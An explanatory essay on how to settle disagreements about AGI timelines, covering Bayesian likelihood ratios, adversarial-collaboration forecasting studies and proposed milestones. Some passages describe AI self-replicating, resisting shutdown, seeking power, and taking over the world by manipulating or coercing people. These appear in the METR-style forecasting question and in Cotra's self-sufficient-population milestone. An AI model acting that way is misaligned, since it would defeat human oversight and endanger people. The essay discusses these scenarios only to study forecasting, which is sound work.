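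They contrast the two decades spent on self-driving cars with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which needed only about three hours of practice against itself to play chess better than any human. Both improved by learning from their own attempts, but developers couldn't let cars learn by crashing. Many other jobs are like driving in this way. A company's know-how is often secret or unwritten, and an AI can't practise on a copy of the company.

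Cotra described how AI companies might get around this by training AI on so many games, coding problems and other simulations that it became very good at learning. As an illustration, she suggested that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000. Narayanan agreed that executives at some companies have this strategy but doubted it would work, because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment.

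The AI Futures Project adds that real-world feedback might not be scarce, since ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day. But most of these conversations end before anyone knows the outcome, such as whether a treatment worked or a contract held up in court, so they would be more useful for learning what people want than what succeeds.

The feedback claim is weakest for AI research itself, because AI companies already use their own latest models and can get this practical experience in-house. *Lab vs. Life* notes that people who expect fast progress also think very strong coding ability might bring general skills that transfer to other work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI can't remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. The disagreement is therefore about how much an AI that has mastered AI research would still have to learn from the rest of the world.

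### What a new model shows

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people were disappointed, and interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged. Its authors found this strange. The paper predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a weak model doesn't support it. In their guide to the paper, they say that an impressive breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either.

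They saw GPT-5 as a different kind of success because it automatically chose when to use a thinking model, which greatly increased the number of people who used one. They also noted that OpenAI was sending engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. If AI companies expected superintelligence to remove every obstacle to adoption, they would have less reason to spend money overcoming them one by one. But a company might also do this to earn revenue while it tries to build superintelligence, as Cotra believes, so the evidence is ambiguous.

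High benchmark scores don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they think benchmarks measure real jobs poorly. In November 2025, both camps said AI might match or beat experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept such results without expecting AI to replace the people who do the jobs.

This defence works only for the diffusion argument. Anyone who expects slow progress because they think AI can't learn from a few examples or correct its own mistakes should change their mind when a model does these things. They should become more confident if several generations of models fail to. Sceptics who use both arguments need to keep them separate, or they can count disappointing models as evidence for their view while dismissing impressive ones as irrelevant.

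### What would change their minds

In 2025, Cotra asked Narayanan about a general-purpose personal assistant, released in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights without special set-up and that he would want to use. He said this would be a big shift. He recalled that after GPT-4 came out, everyone expected such agents within a week, but developers then ran into problems with reliability, context, cost and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI). If they solved all these problems within a year or two, even for one application, he said he would significantly change his view of how quickly AI will affect the world.

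Narayanan said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to be commercially viable because it triple-checked everything. He didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. This is a good test of the missing-capability argument because it separates whether AI can do the work from whether anyone would pay for it.

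He would also see AI learning a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory as evidence against his view. His examples were driving, planning a wedding and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. A smaller test would be whether AI could become fluent in a new language from little more than a phrasebook. Cotra had found no good benchmark for this kind of learning, partly because outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data, so they can't be sure the model is learning something new.

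The most informative evidence might be inside AI companies. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing staff there give AI systems broad authority by letting them lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. But the public would probably not see this, as it would a flight-booking assistant, unless companies were required to disclose it.

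Recursive self-improvement is harder to use as a test. In the main text of their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement "is achieved". The two statements are compatible if achieving it would reduce their confidence in the thesis without refuting it, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how much their confidence would fall or what would count as achieving it.

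Narayanan (2026) gave a similar condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference. According to his outline, the normal-technology framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and he is not worried about recursive self-improvement. But the AI Futures Project predicts very fast growth without any discontinuity. If that happened, Narayanan could say his condition hadn't been met, while the AI Futures Project could say its forecast had come true. The two sides would need to agree on a rate of progress that Narayanan would consider too fast for his framework.

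### Which doubts survive recent progress

The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks they have to give up some of their arguments. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the view the sceptics oppose into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and scale.

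He thinks the strongest objections are only about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than proponents expect. He no longer considers it responsible to call AI fancy autocomplete, or to predict confidently that deep learning is about to hit a wall. One of his reasons is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician announced the proof in November 2026 after working with Claude, and others have independently verified it.

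By this standard, the diffusion argument is unaffected, because it is about speed. The missing-capability argument survives only in a narrower form. A person can still reasonably doubt that AI will soon become dependable in messy situations, but can't base that doubt on a general claim that AI doesn't really reason. The proof also gives little evidence about rare errors in ordinary work, because mathematicians could check every step before relying on it.

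One of Williams's remaining reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability. The historical record seems to support this. *Lab vs. Life* lists the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone as technologies that inspired grand claims but still spread in the normal way. However, none of them could do the work of the people who invented it, so they are weaker precedents for an AI that can.

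Williams doesn't think any of the sceptical arguments is decisive. He concludes that sceptics must accept that their opponents might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

### Which claims can be checked this decade

Narayanan and Kapoor have made few dated predictions. They gave no probabilities in their original essay, and they think detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 are meaningful only to people who already expect superintelligence. They did predict that 2027 would look much like 2025. Narayanan's test of a general assistant has a deadline at the end of 2026, but no written rule for deciding whether an assistant works well enough, beyond his wanting to use it.

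In the joint essay, both camps predicted that in early 2029 the world would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, that humans would still do most jobs, and that AI would be unable to discover new science independently. The last prediction already looks doubtful. Besides the Riemann proof, Williams mentions a computer-checked proof by AI that appears to solve another Millennium Prize problem, one of a set that is among the hardest in mathematics. Whether this falsifies the prediction depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much help the AI had. Since the *AI 2027* team made the same prediction, its failure would show that progress had surprised both sides, though it would be more awkward for the side that expected slower progress.

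Two other predictions are testable in principle but have no deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do these things, and that skilled people are already near the limit. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that humans didn't evolve to be good forecasters, so there is no reason to think they are close to it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes the tools people use, among them AI. This makes the prediction harder to refute, because a human team that can consult the AI it is competing against should lose only when its own judgement makes the AI's answer worse. A fair test would have to specify in advance which tools the humans can use.

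The view would fail most clearly if someone developed and deployed strong AGI by about 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, because their claims depend on one account of how technology affects society.

No result from this decade could prove the slow view right. An uneventful 2029 would not settle the question, because the *AI 2027* team also thought that outcome slightly more likely than not when they signed the joint essay. It would take decades to confirm the claim that AI's economic effects will take decades, or the prediction that humans will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

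## What an indicator must do to settle a disagreement

An event can help decide between the two views only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If a result has a 60% chance of appearing when the short-timeline view is right and a 20% chance when that view is wrong, its likelihood ratio is 3.

### How far evidence moves two people

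Suppose one person gives an 80% probability to "fast", meaning that the short-timeline view is right, and another gives it 10%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The first person's probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the second person's 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A result with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the first person's odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%, and the second person's to 3 to 9, or 25%.

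| What they observe | First person | Second person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 10% | 70 |
| A result with a ratio of 3 | 92% | 25% | 67 |
| A result with a ratio of 30 | 99% | 77% | 22 |

A ratio of 3 changes the second person's mind a lot but hardly narrows the gap, because the first person moves in the same direction. The first person's odds stay 36 times the second's whatever the result. Their probabilities only get close when the evidence is strong enough to push both towards certainty, and evidence that strong is rare. To reach a ratio of 30, a result with a 60% chance in a fast world must have only a 2% chance in a slow one.

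The absence of a result is also evidence. If the claim is true, the result has a 60% chance of appearing and a 40% chance of not appearing. If the claim is false, those chances are 20% and 80%. When the result doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio is therefore 40 ÷ 80, or one half, and the two people lower their estimates to 67% and 5%.

Several weak results can together provide strong evidence if they are independent. Three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27. But AI indicators are rarely independent. A better model usually raises scores on many benchmarks at once, so ten new benchmark records may be little more informative than one.

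### What makes an indicator informative

An indicator can settle a disagreement only if the two sides expect different values for it. This rules out most of AI's social effects, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "anyone's guess" three to five years ahead, even for the capabilities AI already has. They point out that the harm chatbots do by flattering users surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had thought imminent had not materialised when they wrote in 2025. They consider technical capabilities more predictable.

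An indicator must also be observable before the event it predicts. But earlier indicators usually have smaller likelihood ratios, because more can happen between the indicator and the event. For example, a model might write excellent code without ever learning to choose good experiments.

Both sides should agree on the resolution criteria beforehand, since a vague milestone can be met without showing much. The first book by a computer arguably appeared in 1984, when a publisher released a collection of odd prose and poems by a program called Racter. People could easily object afterwards that they had meant a different kind of book, but they can make that kind of objection to any result they don't like.

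Even a small chance of gaming can make an indicator much less informative. Take the result with a 60% chance in a fast world and a 2% chance in a slow one, and suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer would find a way to produce it without the underlying capability. The chance of seeing it rises to 68% in a fast world (60% plus a fifth of the remaining 40%) and about 22% in a slow one, so the likelihood ratio drops from 30 to about 3.

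Finally, outsiders have to be able to observe the indicator. If only AI companies can see it and they publish only impressive results, the public will hear about those results whichever side of the disagreement is right. This requirement is hard to meet while also preventing gaming. Anyone can check a public test, but developers can also train their models on it. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them.

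### When people disagree about the likelihoods

The arithmetic above uses the same likelihood ratio for both people. Suppose the first person gives a benchmark result a ratio of 3, while the second thinks the benchmark measures nothing relevant and so assigns it a ratio of 1. The result moves the first person to 92% and leaves the second at 10%, so the gap grows from 70 points to 82. After five such results, the gap is 90 points if the first person treats them as independent.

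Both people are updating correctly, but from different beliefs about what the benchmark shows, and more results of the same kind will only increase their disagreement. They would do better to look for evidence about the benchmark itself, such as whether models with higher scores also do better in real jobs.

### The search for a near-term disagreement

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted a two-day workshop where people from both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future. Thomas Larsen came from the *AI 2027* side and Sayash Kapoor from the normal-technology side. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, also took part. According to the joint essay in Asterisk, they were "all quite surprised when the effort failed". Carlini then wrote the first draft of the essay, which came out in November 2025.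 Besides some policies that both camps support, it lists forecasts that they share:

- Most existing benchmarks will probably saturate within a few years, meaning that AI will match or beat experts on them. A single system might do this by 2027 or 2028, without special tuning for each test.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still fail regularly at everyday tasks such as booking a flight or filing taxes.
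- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and the world will still look much as it did in 2025.

If both camps give a forecast about the same probability, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 whether or not it comes true. Some of these forecasts are also too weak to be proven wrong. The camps say only that full saturation by 2028 is "possible", and that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't book a flight in 2029. Reliable flight-booking in 2027 wouldn't contradict the second forecast.

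Another problem with the benchmark forecast is that the camps disagree about what saturation would mean. *AI 2027* treats RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of research and software tasks from METR, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests measure real jobs poorly. Saturation could therefore widen the disagreement, even though both camps predicted it. But both accept that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is, and they disagree only about how much, which researchers can measure.

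More fundamentally, the predictions overlap because *AI 2027* also expects AI to behave like a normal technology until it is close to strong AGI. In its account, when AI automates one part of research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up but not dramatically. Two theories that differ mainly about what happens after a certain point will make similar predictions before it. A good leading indicator has to measure something they disagree about earlier, such as how much AI is already speeding up research.

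The agreement has since weakened. Strong AGI as the essay defines it is similar to TED-AI, which the AI Futures Project's forecasters now give a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if there is no major deliberate slowdown. A forecaster at 65% has clearly abandoned the forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. A forecaster at 35% could still hold it, but only if they think the chance of strong AGI arriving during 2028 is less than 15%. The forecast that the world will look much the same in early 2029 has become similarly hard to maintain, although people could still be doing most jobs if companies were slow to use the new systems. The benchmark forecast still stands, because faster progress makes it more likely.

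The change also creates a near-term disagreement. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that 2027 would look much like 2025. If a SAR by the end of 2027 has, say, a 50% chance in a fast world and a 1% chance in a slow one, its arrival would have a likelihood ratio of 50 and would move the person at 10% to about 85%. Its absence would have a ratio of about a half and would move the person at 80% only to 67%. Its arrival would therefore be much stronger evidence for short timelines than its absence would be against them.

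The essay said its authors were working together on metrics that could distinguish their two futures in advance. As of November 2026, no joint set of metrics seems to have appeared. The nearest thing is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that regularly gives AI long, messy tasks in the real world. Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) lists seventeen authors for the paper that launched the project, including Narayanan and Kapoor, and none of them wrote *AI 2027*. CRUX could still help settle the dispute if members of both camps published their probabilities before each test.

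### An eight-week attempt to find cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most thorough search for cruxes, though it concerned AI risk rather than timelines. In this adversarial collaboration, opponents worked together to find evidence that would change their minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

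The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The Institute found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

The participants worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each to forecast, and four that took about an hour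 each. Nearly all of the questions would resolve by 2030.

The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that change had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

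Rosenberg and colleagues rated each question by its value of information, which is how much of a person's uncertainty they should expect the answer to remove. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A person's uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome is zero when they are certain and largest when they put the probability at 50%. The value of a question is how much learning its answer would reduce that uncertainty on average, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. As a share of the person's initial uncertainty, this value ranges from 0% for a useless question to 100% for one whose answer would make them certain of the outcome.

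The median concerned participant's best question scored about 5% on this scale, and the median sceptic's about 10%. For comparison, the result described earlier, which had a 60% chance of occurring in a fast world and 20% in a slow one, would remove about 10% of the uncertainty for both imaginary forecasters. So in eight weeks, capable people typically found questions no more informative than a test with a likelihood ratio of 3.

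A question that informs two people may not bring their views closer, so the study also measured how much each question would reduce disagreement. The best question by this measure asked whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. For this question, the median pair of opponents were a sceptic and a concerned participant, called Blake and Yael in the study.

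| | Blake's probability of catastrophe | Yael's probability of catastrophe | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If AI has these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If evaluators don't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The study combined their forecasts into a 22% chance of "yes" and calculated an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. A simple weighted average of the two gaps is closer to 21.7 points; the study's figure seems to come from its logarithmic measure of disagreement. The question narrows the gap only if the answer is "no", which would make Yael less worried. A "yes" would widen the gap by almost eight points, because Yael's forecast would rise much more than Blake's. A "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 for Yael and 1.1 for Blake.

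Blake's forecast moved less than a typical sceptic's. The median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold after a "yes", from 0.1% to 1%. But the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of a "yes", so this possible rise hardly affected the expected gap.

### Why most of the gap remained

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups simply misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

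One explanation is that what happens by 2030 reveals little about 2100. Another is that a person's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to have later, so a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%. From that starting point, any question is likely to produce a small update. The project may also have missed better questions. It didn't ask how people would update if several surprising things happened together, so its results don't rule out that a group of indicators would close much more than 5% of the gap.

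Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. If an AI were said to have resisted being shut down, a worried person might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a trivial case that barely met the criteria. Some questions were of little use for this reason. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power and preserve themselves whatever their goals, yet a question about published demonstrations of this tendency had no value to the median member of either group. One participant said the answer depended so much on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

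Participants disagreed even about whether rapid economic growth would be evidence for or against catastrophe. They considered a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. Ten of the 22 thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, others as a sign that people had learned to control it. This is the most severe kind of disagreement about likelihoods, because the same observation would lead one person to raise their estimate of the risk and another to lower it.

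The concerned participants and the sceptics also disagreed about whom to trust. Each group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named AI safety researchers said they had halved their own estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecasts at all.

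General differences in outlook lay behind the disagreement. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. So the arrival of such AI would not by itself have settled their argument.

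These results come from 22 people in early 2023, and the ranking of most of the questions could easily be due to chance. Timelines may also be an easier subject, because an indicator from 2028 is better evidence about AI in 2035 than about human survival until 2100. One of the study's better questions, on the speed of AI progress, was whether the computing power needed to match the best performance in a major field would fall a hundredfold within a month by 2030. Both groups thought such a fall would be a sign that AI was improving itself. The median concerned participant gave it about a 15% chance and the median sceptic 2%.

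### Asking experts for better questions

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding informative questions, called conditional trees. Researchers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters which earlier events would most change their minds about the risk of extinction from AI, and turned their responses into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 given different answers to these questions. The Institute reports that the questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most active AI questions on two forecasting websites.

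This suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which indicators matter. In the adversarial collaboration, questions about whether American economic growth would average 4% until 2030, or whether AI would write hit apps, also had no value to the median member of either group. But the "nine times" figure compares the new questions with a weak alternative, and it shows only what would inform those eight superforecasters. In the adversarial collaboration, the questions that sceptics found most informative were mostly not the ones that mattered to their opponents.

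In August 2024, the Institute opened the four best questions to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), along with the question of whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. Users can forecast this outcome twice for each indicator, once assuming the indicator question resolves yes and once assuming it resolves no. Together with a forecast of the indicator itself, those two forecasts give the likelihood ratio a person is using. If the two camps did the same for timelines, they could find out in advance which results would bring their forecasts closer together and which they would only argue about.

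## Milestones and indicators that have been proposed

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025) contains one of the more detailed checklists for telling short timelines from long ones. Steve Newman, a software engineer, described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI he found credible, then listed signs the public would see if AI were on the fast path. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs created later.

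### A slow path and a fast one

In the slow scenario, bigger models and more training data stop bringing large gains. Models' reasoning improves mainly on self-contained problems with checkable answers, which Newman expected to limit their effect on productivity. If AI makes people ten times as fast at half of their job, they finish the whole job only 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05)), and even infinite speed at that half would only double their output. Agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, work poorly, and pundits are still announcing "the Year of the Agent" well after 2030. AI only doubles the productivity of researchers looking for the next breakthrough. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but the world is otherwise much the same.

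In the fast scenario, machines generate good training data, so computing power can make up for shortages of data and talent. AI does most of the work of designing, running and evaluating experiments, and the resulting improvements compound. For an intermediate period, AI is far better than people at self-contained mathematics and coding but still can't set a research agenda. Further breakthroughs then let it learn continuously and keep useful notes during long tasks, and the prediction that 2026 would be the year of the agent comes true.

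Even on this path, Newman struggled to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. About 22 months separated GPT-4 from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and he counted one major breakthrough in that time. He thought AGI needed several more, so it should take at least twice as long, or 44 months, until about September 2028. An earlier date would require lucky breakthroughs, sudden jumps in ability from small improvements, and very fast gains in efficiency. The estimate depends on how one counts breakthroughs, and a commenter on the post doubted that so many were necessary. They thought scaling up existing methods could automate most research engineering, and that the resulting acceleration might quickly supply whatever was still missing.

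### Scoring the public signs

Newman wrote that if the world was on the fast path, many of his signs should show major progress in 2025 and more or less all of them in 2026, so they can now be scored. Four have clearly appeared, at least in software and mathematics.

He wanted sustained progress in reasoning, possibly including superhuman scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026, and AI has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. He also looked for widespread use of agents. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later, and many others changed their minds too. Users also give AI much longer tasks than before, especially programming tasks whose results are easy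 to check. Finally, spending on data centres has kept growing geometrically. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before.

Some of these four signs are more informative than others. Newman's slow scenario also includes increasingly impressive FrontierMath results, so those results barely favour the fast scenario. Useful agents are better evidence for the fast scenario, because in the slow one agents remain disappointing into the 2030s.

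The other six signs are matters of judgement:

- Reasoning that extends to tasks without clear right answers. This has probably lagged, since Redwood Research estimates that AI manages far longer tasks when the results are easy to check. A reader of Newman's draft asked how anyone could measure progress on answers that aren't right or wrong, and Newman replied mainly with other people's impressions and OpenAI's own account of its models.
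- Work that doesn't fit into a chat. Newman's example was drafting a marketing campaign, for which AI would have to find the brand guidelines and the results of past campaigns in a company's files. Agents can search files, but whether the campaign is any good is a matter of opinion.
- Robustness, meaning fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to deliberate tricks. This has improved but is incomplete. One commenter who returned to the post thought that reliability had "improved tremendously" but was still brittle in some sense.
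- Adoption beyond enthusiasts. Newman wanted AI to fit itself into a workplace as a new employee would. Surveys can count users, but they rarely show whether the AI adapted to the work or the workers adapted to the AI, so this sign remains unproven.
- A larger model that is much better on many fronts at once, preferably by the end of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may qualify, though it came a few months late and companies seldom publish the size of their models.
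- One breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models. There is no agreed list of breakthroughs. Newman also allowed that one might come from gradual progress crossing an unnoticed threshold, without any new technique, which makes this sign hard to fail.

In a later comment, Newman wrote that the world was in the awkward intermediate period and closer to his fast scenario than his slow one, but "definitely not in my full-on fast scenario". He thought AI still lacked taste and high-level judgement, and that its most impressive mathematical results always seemed to come with important caveats. The Riemann proof is harder to discount in this way.

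Newman thought that how much AI speeds up AI research was probably the most important indicator, but he left it off the list because he doubted that outsiders could see it. METR's November estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic has since given the public a partial view. The AI Futures Project attributes a 1.7-fold speed-up there to AI. Because progress also depends on chips, a speed-up that large probably requires AI to have more than doubled researchers' productivity, and the slow scenario allows at most a doubling. If METR's estimate is right, it is stronger evidence against that scenario than anything on the list.

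### Milestones that AI researchers named

Newman chose his signs alone, but Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they asked the researchers which milestones might indicate that AI was rapidly accelerating its own development. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

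Coding came up most often, eight times. A professor suggested the milestone of AI writing 10,000 lines of code without an error, because it could then rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library researchers use to build AI models.

In four interviews, researchers named the length of tasks AI can complete as a key measure. One wanted to know when METR's time horizon would reach 40 hours and guessed that it would take another five doublings. At four months per doubling, it would reach 40 hours in spring 2027, 20 months after the interviews. But METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, so AI could reach 40 hours without anyone being able to confirm it.

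Demonstrations of autonomous research came up five times. One researcher would be impressed if AI trained a language model with seven billion parameters (a small one by current standards) with almost no human help, even if it couldn't do so reliably.

Uplift came up three times, and one participant specified a tenfold uplift for AI researchers. A commenter on Newman's post had already proposed a similar milestone, in which AI makes an AI company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster without it, and gave it about a 20% chance by January 2027. It now looks very unlikely by then, since Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift in August 2026 was only 2. Another commenter thought that AI short of AGI could at most double researchers' productivity, because methods that work in small models often fail in large ones, and adding a new method to a large system requires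 deep knowledge of all its parts. A careful study that found an uplift of 5 would be strong evidence against this view, even though the milestone requires twice that uplift.

The frequencies don't show how many researchers would endorse each milestone, because participants named whatever came to mind. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and Field and colleagues recruited some of them because they had published on self-improving AI. One author, working alone, sorted most of the answers into themes, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have counted them the same way.

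The popularity of coding is also a little odd. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Coding mostly measures the ability to carry them out. A few suggestions focused on the ideas instead. A PhD student wanted to see AI propose a new way of refining models after their initial training and show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a large technology company would take explosive growth more seriously if models became better at judging research ideas in fields they hadn't trained on.

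A forecasting researcher suggested watching what companies do with their best models, and thought that keeping very advanced systems for internal use would be a sign of fast takeoff. Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to do this. If they are right, the public would not see most of the other milestones.

### Indicators matched to cruxes

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a more systematic list in April 2026. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, identified five areas to monitor and matched four of them to a question that divides forecasters. (Language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

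| Area | What to monitor | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests designed to defeat memorisation | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
| Research automation | The share of AI research tasks that AI does, and its contribution to new research directions | Whether AI could speed up its own development |
| Economic utility | Productivity, and adoption that goes beyond pilot projects | How far economic change lags behind capability |
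| Investment in computing | The cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring gains | Whether returns to scale are diminishing |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of skills relevant to national security, such as hacking | None; included for security reasons |

This arrangement helps because each result affects only the belief it is relevant to. For example, flat productivity statistics would support the diffusion argument but would not be evidence about how well AI reasons.

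The assessment of fluid intelligence soon became outdated. The table puts AI well below experts on FrontierMath and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorisation. But an earlier chapter reports that in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70%, and FrontierMath's hardest tier has since saturated. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month, and secret question sets controlled by someone other than the AI companies. This would keep the indicator useful, but changing the questions often makes it harder to compare scores from year to year.

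They also rate how robust various signals are, meaning how consistent and independent the signals are rather than how well they predict dates. The highest ratings go to trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts, and the lowest to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact. But the most robust signals aren't necessarily the most useful for settling the dispute. Enormous investment may be necessary for powerful AI but doesn't guarantee it. And forecasts move earlier partly because forecasters have seen the same new models as everyone else.

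Two of the report's examples include thresholds. People who assume long timelines should reconsider if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless caution against tying automatic policy responses to such thresholds. Whether AI has met the second threshold depends on how one measures automation, because AI might do 90% of the tasks in a laboratory while people still make the few decisions that determine whether the research succeeds.

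### An AI population that could survive alone

At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to propose a completely self-sufficient AI population as a milestone that would be harder to water down than AGI. This is a set of AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To meet this requirement, AI would have to operate robots that maintain power stations and data centres, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips, and build new power sources. To keep growing, it would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with threats such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She expected many people who say that AGI is already here to find this absurd. She considered that an advantage, since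 a vague phrase like "virtually all cognitive tasks" lets people agree on a date while imagining very different things.

Cotra wanted to forecast whether AI could take over the world. The milestone is closely connected to the risk of extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. But the milestone is not a safe deadline for precautions. Cotra points out that AI might control the world while still depending on people for some physical work, and might obtain the machinery it needs by manipulating or coercing them.

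The milestone also depends on deployment. AI might be able to run a power station but not be in charge of any, in which case the population might not survive. Cotra expects the chip and AI industries to automate themselves within a couple of years of AI gaining the necessary abilities, because they aren't heavily regulated and are keen on new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably expect this to take much longer, so her forecast tests the diffusion argument as well as the missing-capability argument. But if the date passed without such a population, it might be unclear which argument was right.

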